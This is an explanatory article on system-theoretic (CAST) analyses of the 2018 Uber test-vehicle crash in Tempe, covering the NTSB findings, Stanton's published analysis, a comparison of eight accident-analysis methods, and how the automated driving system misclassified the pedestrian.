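# System-theoretic analyses of the 2018 Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe

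## The crash and how CAST analyses an accident

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), the part of the ride-hailing company that worked on driverless cars, had fitted the Volvo, a test vehicle, with an automated driving system (ADS), the sensors, computers and software that did all the driving on routes the company had mapped. An employee, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch over the ADS and take control in an emergency. Official documents call her the "vehicle operator".

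Safety engineers have analysed the crash as a failure of control. They ask what each part of the system, from the braking software up to the state government, was meant to prevent, what information it had, and why it did not prevent this death. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the theory behind these questions, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the procedure for applying STAMP to a past accident.

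### The crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), has the fullest account of what happened that night.

The safety driver left Uber's garage at 9:14 p.m. to run an established 11.2-mile test loop that included downtown Tempe. The car was on its second loop and had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes when it came north up Mill Avenue in the right-hand lane at 45 mph, the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was crossing from the median towards the east side, pushing the bicycle on her left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north.

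The ADS detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car still had roughly 350 feet to travel. It tracked her until impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, and it did not slow down for her. The car was slowing slightly only because the ADS had planned a right turn at the next intersection. With 1.2 seconds left, the ADS determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber ATG had designed it to leave such an emergency to the safety driver.

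From about 6 seconds before the crash, the safety driver was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Herzberg died at the scene, and the safety driver was unhurt.

### What the investigators published, and when

Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable cause of the accidents it investigates and to recommend ways to prevent more. It does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. It published its evidence on the Tempe crash in two instalments, eighteen months apart.

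The NTSB released the first, a four-page *Preliminary Report*, on 24 May 2018. News coverage that day, such as Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), reported that the sensors had detected Herzberg seconds before the collision. A week later, the Eno Center for Transportation observed in *Three Takeaways from NTSB’s Preliminary Report* (2018) that the document left many questions unanswered, though it was the first official federal report on a crash involving an automated driving system.

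In November 2019 the NTSB opened its public docket, which holds the factual reports and records behind the investigation, and on 19 November it adopted its final report. The board named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the ADS as the probable cause, and listed failings at Uber ATG among the contributing factors. The final report differs from the earlier one in ways that affect how to read the analyses based on them.

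| | *Preliminary Report*, May 2018 | NTSB final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection of Herzberg | about 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds before impact |
| ADS recognises an emergency | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Safety driver's attention | by her own account, on the ADS display, with neither of her phones in use | on her phone, according to phone records and cabin video |
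| Uber ATG as an organisation | almost nothing | training, supervision, safety policies, the change from two employees per car to one |
| Public authorities | almost nothing | federal guidance and Arizona's requirements for testing |

The timings barely changed, but the third row changes the questions an analyst should ask. If the safety driver was reading the ADS display, as she told investigators, the analyst should ask why her job made her look away from the road. If she was watching television, the analyst should ask how an employee could do that on a public road without her employer noticing. Anyone writing before November 2019 had only her version from the NTSB, and had to work out how Uber ATG was managed from other sources or leave it out.

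### Safety as a problem of control

Accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of failures. In Leveson's example from *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, water gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and at a certain pressure the tank may explode. On this view, preventing accidents means keeping parts from failing or putting barriers between one failure and the next.

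After the Tempe crash, NTSB investigators examined the Volvo's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels and tyres, and found no defect that could have affected its performance. According to the *Preliminary Report*, the ADS data showed every part of the system operating normally, with no faults or diagnostic messages. An investigator looking for a failed component would have had only the woman in the driver's seat left to consider.

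Leveson objects that the chain suits machines that wear out, and software does not wear out. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Usually the developers assumed something false about the world, or left some state of it unhandled. Ordinary hardware can contribute to accidents in the same way. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were restarting it after maintenance, even though every protective device worked as designed. An automatic protection system had closed the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare. This also kept gas from escaping, and the pressure rose beyond what the relief devices could handle.

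Leveson proposed STAMP in 2004 to cover accidents like this as well as the older kind. She treats safety as a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact, and she describes it through safety constraints, which are conditions the system must meet to avoid a hazard. For example, the pressure in a reactor must stay below a certain value, and an automated car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians. An accident happens when the combined behaviour of the parts violates a constraint. A broken valve can cause this, and so can a badly written requirement or a manager's decision.

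Control enforces constraints, and the basic unit of control is a loop. Running a bath is an example. The person at the tap is the controller, and the water in the tub is the process she controls. The safety constraint is that the water stays below the rim. Her control actions are opening and closing the tap, and her feedback is what she sees and hears of the water. She also has a belief about how full the tub is and how fast it is filling, which STAMP calls the process model. She acts on this belief whether or not it is accurate.

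Suppose every bath she has run in this flat took ten minutes to fill, so she leaves the room for eight. That morning the building's caretaker had raised the water pressure without telling anyone, and the bath overflows. The tap, tub and pipes all worked, and she did what had been safe the day before. But her process model was out of date, and in the next room she got no feedback that could correct it.

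Some of the controllers in an automated car are programs. *STPA Introduction*, a set of teaching slides by Thomas (2020), calls the process model "beliefs" for both people and machines, and adds a control algorithm, the rule a controller uses to choose an action based on its beliefs. For software, the beliefs are stored values, such as the type of object ahead and its probable path. According to Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, control is inadequate if a controller lacks any of four things: a suitable goal, a means of changing the system's state, a sound model of the system, or a way of finding out what state it is in.

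The caretaker belongs in the analysis too, because his decision about the pressure affected what the bather could safely do, and she had no way of knowing about it. Such loops, stacked on top of one another, form a control structure, a hierarchy in which commands and rules pass down and feedback passes up. At Tempe, the ADS steered and braked the car, the safety driver supervised the ADS, managers at Uber ATG supervised her, and public authorities had some say over the company. Each was a controller with a process model that could be wrong.

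Leveson tends to overstate the contrast with older thinking. Reason's Swiss cheese model of 1990, which pictures an accident as a path through holes in successive barriers, already put great weight on training gaps, poor equipment design and management decisions, as Wong and Pawlicki point out. They see systemic models as adding context and influence that runs both ways. In their example, a front-line worker does something unsafe partly because a manager wrote a bad procedure, and the procedure was bad partly because the front line had not been reporting problems. A control structure has arrows in both directions, so it can show this loop, which a row of dominoes or slices cannot.

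A controller can go wrong in four ways. The list comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the STAMP method for finding hazards before an accident, and it appears in much the same form in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) and in Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*. Applied to a car's brakes:

1. A needed action is missing. Someone is in the road and nothing applies the brakes.
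2. An action is itself unsafe. The car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag with a lorry close behind.
3. An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car brakes for the person in the road when it can no longer stop.
4. An action lasts too long or stops too soon. The car releases the brakes before it has slowed enough.

A designer who guards against one of these can introduce another. Uber told the NTSB that it kept emergency braking off while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". This guarded against unnecessary braking, but it also meant that the car might not brake when it needed to.

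The list only describes what a controller did. To explain why, Leveson looks for causes throughout the control loop. The control algorithm may be wrong, the process model may have been wrong from the start (through poor training, say, or a software flaw), or feedback may have been missing, false or late. The parts that carry out commands or take measurements can also break.

### The five steps of CAST

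Analysts have used CAST on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, among other cases listed in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Leveson set out the procedure in her *CAST Handbook* (2019). Joel Parker Henderson's online summary of the handbook, *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, divides the procedure into five steps. Leveson's analysis of the Moerdijk explosion shows what these steps produce.

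**The analyst assembles the facts.** This means deciding where the system begins and ends, naming the loss, and identifying the hazard, which is the state of the system that led to the loss under the conditions of the day. The analyst derives the safety constraints that should have prevented the hazard, then describes the events without drawing conclusions or assigning blame, and examines the physical equipment. At Moerdijk, for example, the operators were warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene when it reacted with the catalyst pellets inside. Gas formed, the discharge closed and the pressure rose. While describing the events, the analyst should note questions to take up in the later steps, such as why nobody expected the reaction.

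To **model the control structure**, the analyst draws the controllers that were meant to control this hazard, with the controls and feedback between them. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation*, which applies CAST to a road collision, uses solid downward arrows for control and dashed upward arrows for feedback. Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk includes physical safeguards, plant operations, Shell's management and the Dutch regulators. She also records what each manager was responsible for, what authority they had and whom they answered to.

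The analyst **examines each controller** in the diagram, whether a person, program or organisation, and records how it contributed to the loss, what information or beliefs it acted on, what was wrong with them, and the circumstances at the time. This step takes most of the work. At Moerdijk, the circumstances help explain why the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot, did not respond to alarms, and never used the manual trip switches. Nobody had trained them to start up the plant, and the automatic control system, which was set up for normal running, gave them little or no help. They expected alarms during a start-up, and no instrument showed how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. Everyone, including the designers, also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientific tests had once shown this, but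 the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

CAST also looks for flaws in the control structure as a whole, because some weaknesses belong to no single controller. Henderson's summary lists communication and coordination, the system for storing and sharing safety information, the design of safety management, culture, economics, and change over time. Before the explosion at Shell Moerdijk, the new catalyst had led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, without an explosion. Leveson asked whether information about those incidents had entered the company's safety records, and whether the people at Moerdijk had seen it and thought it did not apply to them. The regulators, short of resources, mostly checked that Shell had the right written procedures.

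**Propose improvements.** The recommendations should strengthen the control structure, so they can concern any level of it. Each needs someone responsible for carrying it out and later feedback on whether it worked.

Limited evidence suggests that CAST finds causes other methods miss. *Investigation of the Use of CAST at the NRC* (2021) describes how Thomas, Birla and colleagues taught the method to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The staff used it to analyse events from the nuclear industry and identified causes that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. However, Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, so the evaluation was not independent of CAST's developers. Finding more causes also does not necessarily make an analysis better.

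### Why the action made sense at the time

The third step rests on the assumption that people mostly do what seems reasonable to them, given what they know and what they are trying to get done. The analyst therefore asks why an unsafe action looked safe. A 2024 report from the same MIT group, on an error with laboratory data, describes the aim of CAST as finding out why actions that proved unsafe "appeared reasonable at the time".

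One reason for asking is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think that those involved could have foreseen it. Henderson treats the phrases "should have", "could have" and "if only" as warning signs of this bias. "The safety driver should have been watching the road" is true, but it doesn't explain why she wasn't. Wong and Pawlicki see attention to context as the main protection against hindsight bias, since the same act can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. For example, the bather who left the room for eight minutes had been right to do so every time before.

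The other reason is practical. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* use the term "root cause seduction" for the comfort of finding one culprit, usually an operator or a technical fault. If the company dismisses the operator, the next one will face the same screen, long uneventful hours and lack of supervision. The slides compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole. Blame also leaves investigators with less information, because people who expect punishment hide what they know.

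Explaining why a safety driver watched television at 45 mph does not justify it, and CAST has no method for deciding guilt. It does require analysts to treat everyone involved evenly. The engineers who decided how the ADS would respond to an emergency, and the managers who put one person in the car instead of two, also had reasons that looked good to them. An analysis that excuses the driver and then lists everything her managers "failed" to do has only shifted the blame from her to them.

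CAST is vulnerable to hindsight. The analyst knows how the accident ended before listing the safety constraints, and can easily list a control whose absence led to a death as something the system plainly needed. The remedy is evidence about what each controller knew and believed, which an analyst can get only if somebody asked. At Moerdijk, nobody had asked the designers why the control system gave no help during start-up, and Leveson, working from the official accident report, could only surmise some of the reasons behind Shell's management decisions. Analysts of the Tempe crash who work from the published record can likewise reconstruct the beliefs of Uber's engineers and managers only as far as the NTSB's interviews and documents allow.

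## The published CAST analyses and the control structure they describe

Searches in English and Japanese found one published CAST analysis of the Tempe crash, though they could have missed a thesis or a workshop talk. Neville Stanton, a professor of human factors engineering at the University of Southampton, wrote it as part of a larger study. The RAC Foundation, a British transport research charity, published *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, 2019) in March 2019. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019), an article in the journal *Safety Science*, repeats the analysis with small changes of wording. Other studies examine the crash as the failure of a whole system without using STAMP, including Macrae (2022), *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management* (Appicharla, 2025), and Appicharla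 (2026).

### A test case for British road safety

In June 2018 the British government announced £480,000 for the RAC Foundation to try out new ways of investigating road collisions. Britain has permanent bodies that investigate air, sea and rail accidents but none for roads, where about 1,700 people die each year. The foundation commissioned Stanton to advise on which method its investigators should use. He chose eight methods, including CAST, and applied each to the Tempe crash. The CAST analysis consists of a diagram and about 300 words in an appendix.

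In the journal version, Stanton and colleagues explain that they chose this case because the method had to work for both automated and ordinary cars. They thought the collision very similar to those in which ordinary cars hit pedestrians and cyclists.

Stanton wrote eight months before the NTSB's final report, relying on the board's *Preliminary Report* and news coverage, including stories from the Guardian, the BBC and CityLab. The coverage mattered because the *Preliminary Report* had only the safety driver's explanation of what she was looking at. Cabin video showed her glancing down several times before the crash, and she told investigators that she was monitoring the ADS display. Journalists reported the Tempe police's allegation that she was streaming the television show *The Voice* on her phone. By the police's count, she looked down 204 times in 11.8 miles and had her eyes off the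 road for 6 minutes 47 seconds, more than a quarter of the time. Stanton recorded both accounts but based his analyses on the police's, usually qualifying it with "allegedly".

He warned that details might change as the investigation went on, but argued that this would hardly affect a comparison of methods. He was probably right, though such changes would matter more to anyone reading the CAST analysis to learn about the crash itself.

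### The control structure

Stanton's diagram has six levels, with the car and its surroundings at the bottom and international bodies at the top.

The lowest level contains a control loop. Two controllers, the safety driver and the vehicle's automation, act on the car's movement through actuators and learn about the road through sensors. Stanton marks three failures in this loop: nobody braked, Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) was off, and the automation did not warn the safety driver that someone was in the road.

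Stanton places the phone, the road, the weather, the lighting, the signs and other road users, including Elaine Herzberg, around the control loop. He counts her crossing as an ineffective control action because there was a sign against crossing at that point, but says the paved median on her preferred path, the small size of the sign and the darkness help to explain it. He also counts the software's early misclassification of Herzberg as a failure in how the car dealt with its surroundings.

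The police and Uber's supervisors are one level up. The failure at this level is that the police did not detect and arrest Herzberg, whose autopsy found methamphetamine and marijuana. Uber as a company is at the next level. Its training and procedures did not guard against drivers using their phones, and its engineers disabled City Safety, the Volvo system that included the AEB, without recognising the hazard.

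Above Uber, Stanton groups the regulators of California and Arizona with several other bodies:

- the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety
- SAE, a society of automotive engineers that writes technical standards
- the local council

SAE had no standard for testing automated vehicles on the road. The council had paved the median in a way that made it look like a crossing, then put up a small, unlit sign to tell people it wasn't one. One level up, the federal and state governments had no regulations for testing automated vehicles and required no risk assessment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), at the top level, had no standard for vehicle automation. Stanton also puts Volvo at that level, because it let Uber disable City Safety.

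Much of this, especially on Uber as an organisation and on public authorities, goes beyond what the NTSB had published by then. Stanton looked for failures at those levels because the method requires it, and the NTSB later named contributing factors at both.

The same discipline can also produce an entry with little content, as it does for the police. To prevent the crash in the way the diagram implies, officers would have had to find and arrest a woman walking a bicycle before she reached Mill Avenue, which only someone who knew about the crash would consider a missing control. Stanton names no duty that the police neglected or information that they ignored. The entry seems to be there because the autopsy found drugs.

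Stanton sorts the failures into three groups, using a scheme adapted from Leveson: constraints that controllers did not enforce, control actions that were carried out badly, and feedback that was poor or missing. His one general conclusion is that the failures were "to do mainly with control rather than feedback".

That conclusion doesn't hold up well. In another of his eight analyses, which maps the tasks involved in the drive, he notes that the car did not monitor the driver's alertness. This is missing feedback that the CAST diagram leaves out. The missing pedestrian warning was also information that should have reached a controller. Then in November 2019 the NTSB named Uber ATG's ineffective oversight of its safety drivers as a contributing factor. That is a lack of feedback at least as much as a lack of rules, if managers do not find out that a driver is watching television.

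### What a fuller CAST analysis would ask

Stanton writes that CAST produces a control structure and then a more detailed analysis of key people in it. His Tempe analysis includes only the control structure. He also credits CAST with covering flaws in people's mental models, which STAMP calls process models, but he gives no process model for any controller in the diagram. He identifies what each controller failed to do but seldom explains why.

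For example, Stanton lists the engineers' decision to disable City Safety as an unidentified hazard. But he also reports in his background account that they disabled it because it might react to false obstacles and make the car drive erratically, so they had identified a hazard and dealt with it. An analyst using CAST would then ask what they thought would protect a pedestrian once the system was off. They were probably relying on the safety driver, so the analyst would also ask what they believed she could do, alone in the car on an eight-hour shift with a tablet for noting events.

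The safety driver's entry in the diagram is a missing control action, "no braking". Elsewhere in the same appendix, Stanton suggests why she might have been watching her phone: long shifts, repetitive work, nobody else in the car, and a sense that the automation was reliable. CAST is meant to collect these circumstances, but he lists them under fault tree analysis. The RAC Foundation version suggests that her phone use "could be related to" these conditions. In the journal version, Stanton and colleagues change this to "probably related", on the same evidence.

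The analysis also lacks a stated loss, system hazard or set of safety constraints. Stanton uses "hazard" for defects in control, such as a time lag or a faulty sensor, whereas in STAMP a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system. Without constraints, it is hard to tell which of the failures he lists mattered. SAE had no standard for road testing in 2018, but to show that this was a cause of the crash, an analyst would have to say what such a standard would have required and why Uber would have followed it.

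### What the final report changed

The largest correction is that two separate systems could have braked the car. One was Volvo's AEB, which Appicharla, citing the final report, notes switched off automatically whenever the ADS was driving. The other was the ADS itself, which Uber ATG had designed to hold back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, a feature called action suppression. In Stanton's account, the automation identified the pedestrian and activated the AEB, which did not respond because Uber's engineers had disabled it. Merging the two systems in this way leaves out Uber ATG's decision to delay braking in its own system.

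Stanton is inconsistent about what the software recognised, saying in one place that it identified the pedestrian at its third attempt and in another that it settled on a bicycle. The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. This is the kind of false assumption about the world that Leveson looks for in software, and it explains much more than "initial misclassification" does.

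Stanton also gets some smaller details wrong. He describes the road as unlit, but the NTSB found that street lights lit it, so darkness probably explains less about why Herzberg crossed where she did than he suggests. He was also waiting for a full report from the NHTSA, although the NTSB was running the investigation. This error matters more than it would in most papers because the NHTSA is one of the controllers whose conduct the analyst has to examine.

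The final report gave facts about Uber's organisation that Stanton could not have known. At the time of the crash, Uber ATG had no corporate safety division and no dedicated safety manager to assess the risk of testing on public roads. It had also removed the second employee from its cars. Stanton knew that the safety driver worked alone, but he does not mention that Uber had previously put two employees in each car, so he could not ask why that changed.

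The NTSB's findings on government are also more specific than Stanton's. He wrote that there were no federal or state regulations for testing. The NTSB found that federal guidance existed and named twelve areas of safety, but included little on how to achieve safety in any of them. Companies could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment, and the NHTSA published no evaluation of those it received. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reported that the board called on federal regulators to create a process for reviewing automated test vehicles before they use public roads.

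### Eight methods on one crash

The British project had asked for four of the eight methods: CAST, AcciMap, fault tree analysis and a classification scheme called HFACS. Stanton added two from recent research and two that collision analysts had mentioned to him.

AcciMap, the method eventually preferred, comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who published it in 1997. The analyst draws a row for each level of a system, from equipment up to government, places decisions and events in the rows, and draws arrows from each one to those it influenced. Stanton first drew an Actor Map, which shows who and what could have influenced the crash at each level. Its 19 "actors" include people, organisations and objects such as the road, the signs and the bicycle.

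All four sets of criteria came from existing work. The systemic test was how many of Rasmussen's six levels a method normally covers. The theoretical test was how many of seven principles of accident causation it can represent. Under these principles, which also originate with Rasmussen, accidents have many interacting contributing factors and involve many actors. The levels of the system are poorly connected, with weak communication and feedback between them. Behaviour drifts from safe to unsafe under pressures such as cost, and several triggering events coincide.

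| Method | What the analyst draws | Result for the Tempe crash | Levels covered (of 6) | Principles covered (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | Decisions and events at each level, joined by arrows | 39 decisions, actions and events | 6 | 6 |
| CAST | A control structure with the flaws marked | Flaws at every level | 6 | 5 |
| Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) | Networks of tasks, information and actors | Poor performance in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 items of information and 5 of 19 actors and objects | 5 | 5 |
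| Fault tree analysis | A tree of immediate causes | Three main branches: where Herzberg crossed, the disabled AEB, the safety driver's late reaction | 4 | 5 |
| Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS) | A table of failures sorted by type | An overloaded safety driver, and risky behaviour that Uber had not identified | 4 | 5 |
| Sequential Timed Event Plotting (STEP) | A timeline with a row for each actor | The sequence from leaving the garage to the 911 call | 4 | 5 |
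| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Functions whose normal variation can combine badly | 7 of 13 functions behaved unexpectedly | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-Tie | Threats and defences on one side, consequences on the other | Six threats, and no defence that worked | 3 | 4 |

For the methodological and practical criteria, the scorers mostly gave ratings of low, medium or high. CAST and AcciMap compare as follows.

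| Criterion | AcciMap | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliability | Medium | Not applicable |
| Evidence of validity | Medium | Not applicable |
| Complexity | Low | High |
| Reliance on subject experts | Medium | High |
| Ease of tracing influences | High | Medium |
| Suitability for road collisions | High | High |
| Built-in classification of causes | No | Yes |
| Ease of use | High | Low |
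| Time to apply | Low | High |
| Training needed | Low | Medium |
| Simplicity of interpretation | High | Medium |
| Need for tools beyond pen and paper | Low | Medium |
| Evidence of practical impact | Medium | Medium |

CAST's only advantage in the comparison is its built-in classification. AcciMap covers one more principle and is quicker to use and easier to learn, so Stanton and colleagues recommend it. They add that AcciMap was also preferred in earlier comparisons in outdoor recreation, defence and rail. They object that CAST's control structure takes time and knowledge to draw, and that complex human and organisational factors are hard to fit into it.

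They also object that CAST assumes a hierarchy where the real relationships may not be hierarchical, as their own diagram illustrates. It puts Volvo, Uber's supplier, on the top level with the ISO, above the federal government and two levels above the NHTSA, which regulates carmakers.

The AcciMap includes more context than the CAST diagram, although the same researchers drew both from the same evidence. It includes California's revocation of the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company would not apply for permits, the Arizona governor's encouragement to test there instead, the race to release the first driverless car, and the eight-hour shifts with one driver. CAST also allows for such factors, since Leveson's procedure has a step for economics, culture and change over time, but the Tempe analysis skips that step.

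### Recommendations

The CAST analysis ends without recommendations, although proposing improvements is the method's last step. The study's 21 recommendations come from the AcciMap. Those closest to the car are the most concrete:

- Put two drivers in each test car, give both of them controls, and have them swap tasks regularly so that one is always watching the road.
- Leave the car's built-in safety systems on, including the AEB.
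- Put phones in the glovebox before the car moves.

Stanton also recommends that Uber analyse the driver's tasks and workload and run pilot studies with drivers to find problems. For city planners, Stanton recommends improving the lighting and fencing off medians that are not part of a crossing. Stanton further recommends that governments require permits for road tests and enforce them, and that standards bodies write standards for vehicle automation and its testing.

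Most of these would also address failures in the CAST diagram. However, Stanton assigns them to levels of the system and proposes none of the follow-up that CAST requires.

### How far to trust the comparison

Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker, with 32, 17 and 19 years in the field respectively, did the scoring for the RAC Foundation. According to the journal article, which all three co-wrote, the authors rated the practical criteria from their expertise and their own experience applying the methods. They used no outside scorers and do not report how closely their ratings agreed. Simple favouritism is unlikely to explain the result, since the study's EAST variant, which Stanton helped to invent, did not win. But not all the earlier comparisons they cite as confirmation are independent, since Salmon led the one on outdoor recreation and Stanton led the one on defence.

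Two of the four sets of criteria come from Rasmussen, who also devised AcciMap, and Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap's good results on his principles are perhaps no surprise. The number of principles met is also a crude measure. CAST scores five, but so do a timeline and a fault tree, although Stanton and colleagues say the timeline offers no systems analysis and the fault tree is arguably reductionist. AcciMap misses only one principle, drift from safe to unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding diagrams of feedback loops to cover it, and note that some users of CAST already do this.

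A more serious gap concerns reliability, which is whether different analysts reach the same result from the same evidence. Stanton and colleagues call reliability and validity arguably the most important methodological criteria, but admit that there is little evidence of either for most of the methods. They did not test reliability by giving the Tempe evidence to several analysts working separately. AcciMap's "medium" rating is weak support, because the method has no built-in classification and depends on the analyst's judgement. The RAC Foundation version recommends studies of AcciMap's reliability and validity before investigators adopt it.

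The study also scores a fuller version of CAST than the one it carries out. It rates the method as slow and complex, which is fair to the full procedure, but its published analysis is short because it omits the examination of each controller, the step that takes most of the work. The study therefore reports the effort CAST requires without showing what the full analysis yields.

The recommendation is still sensible for its original purpose, because AcciMap is quick enough for a road investigation body with many collisions and newly trained staff. Expert analyses of one crash, based on incomplete evidence, cannot establish which method gives the better explanation.

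### Hazards, constraints and controllers

Stanton does not state a loss, system hazards or safety constraints, so the first table below lists ones derived from facts in the NTSB's final report. None of the table's entries comes from a published CAST analysis.

| Loss | Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury of a road user | The car heads towards a person in the road and does not slow or steer away in time | The car must keep a safe distance from people, wherever they cross |
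| Death or injury of a road user | The ADS is driving and nobody in the car is watching the road | Someone ready to take over must watch the road whenever the ADS is driving |
| Death or injury of a road user | A company tests an ADS on public roads without controlling the risks from its known limits | Road tests must not start or continue until someone has assessed those risks and brought them under control |

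The second table lists the controllers from the ADS up to federal regulators. The third column contains only failures from Stanton's published analysis. The responsibilities in the second column and the additions in the fourth are inferences from facts the NTSB reported, and the board did not describe them in terms of control. A dash means the source adds no failure for that controller.

| Controller | Responsibility | Failure in Stanton's CAST analysis | Added from NTSB facts |
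|---|---|---|---|
| ADS: tracking | Recognise people in the road and predict their paths | Misclassified Herzberg at first | Its design did not allow for jaywalking pedestrians |
| ADS: emergency response | Brake, or warn the safety driver in time | Gave no warning of a pedestrian | Held back braking for one second after detecting the emergency |
| Volvo's AEB | Brake if nothing else does | Uber's engineers had disabled it | Switched off automatically whenever the ADS was driving |
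| Safety driver | Watch the road and take over in an emergency | Did not brake | Was looking at her phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |
| Uber's supervisors | Find out whether safety drivers are watching the road, and act if they are not | — | Oversaw the safety drivers ineffectively |
| Uber ATG's engineers and managers | Assess and control the risks of testing | Did not guard against phone use or recognise the hazard of disabling City Safety | Assessed risk inadequately, had no safety division and removed the second employee |
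| Volvo | Prevent unsafe changes to its safety systems | Let Uber disable City Safety | — |
| Police | Keep impaired people out of traffic | Did not detect and arrest Herzberg | — |
| Local council | Make clear where pedestrians can cross | Built a median that looked like a crossing, with a small unlit sign | The brick median looked like a pathway |
| State of Arizona | Allow road tests only with adequate safeguards | Had no regulations for testing | Its transportation department oversaw testing insufficiently |
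| SAE and ISO | Provide standards for automation and testing | Had no such standards | — |
| Federal government and NHTSA | Check that companies control the risks of road tests | Had no regulations for testing and required no risk assessment | Left safety self-assessments voluntary and published no evaluation of them |

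## How the software classified and tracked the pedestrian

The ADS's steering and braking depended on recognising people in the road and predicting where they were going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, available in the public docket, explains how the software did this and what it recorded on the night of the crash. The final report gives the same account with some corrections.

### From sensors to a motion plan

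Three kinds of sensor looked for objects around the car. A lidar on the roof measured distance by timing reflected laser pulses and had a range of just over 100 metres. Eight radars did the same with radio waves and could reach 180 metres in a narrow beam. Eleven cameras supplied images. The software combined the data, giving priority to certain sensors and to the most recent detections, and then worked through a chain of steps:

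1. It tracked each object, recording its positions and calculating its speed and heading.
2. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
3. It assigned a goal, meaning what an object of that class would typically do in that place.
4. It predicted several possible paths from the goal and the tracking history, which is the list of places where it had already detected the object.
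5. It compared those paths with the car's own motion plan. If they crossed, it changed the plan or began to avoid a hazard.

The ADS normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a travel lane the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it assumed that the object would stay where it was and counted it as an obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no goal, but the ADS could still use their measured speed and direction to predict that they would cross the road, though only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

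When the software reclassified an object, it also ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its new path. It would then treat someone who had already walked ten feet across the road as an object that had just appeared.

### The record from 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact

Uber ATG gave investigators the ADS data and a playback of what the sensors had detected. The NTSB used them to build a timeline, which is shortened here. Each classification and prediction applied until the next one.

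| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | First detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | None | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Some | Along the left through lane, next to the car's lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Lost at each change | Stationary after a change, along the left lane when the class held |
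| 2.6 | Bicycle | None | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Some | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Radar probably detected Herzberg first because she was still beyond the lidar's range. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, when she was almost exactly 100 metres away, based on the car's speed and position. The software treated this as a new object instead of joining it to the radar's track, so it had no estimate of her speed. The cameras may have added little at that distance. On the recording from the ADS's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact.

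From 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS switched between predicting that the pedestrian was standing still and predicting that she was travelling north along the next lane, in the same direction as the car. Neither would bring her into the car's way, so the ADS did not slow down for her. It never predicted that she would keep walking across the road.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane, and the ADS planned to steer around her on the right. She was walking from the car's left to its right, so this plan would have steered the car towards where she was heading. By 1.2 seconds, the car could no longer steer around her. The ADS now classified her as a bicycle in the car's lane and detected an emergency, but action suppression then delayed braking. It had probably still predicted her direction wrongly, since it usually assumed that a bicycle in a travel lane would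 ride along it.

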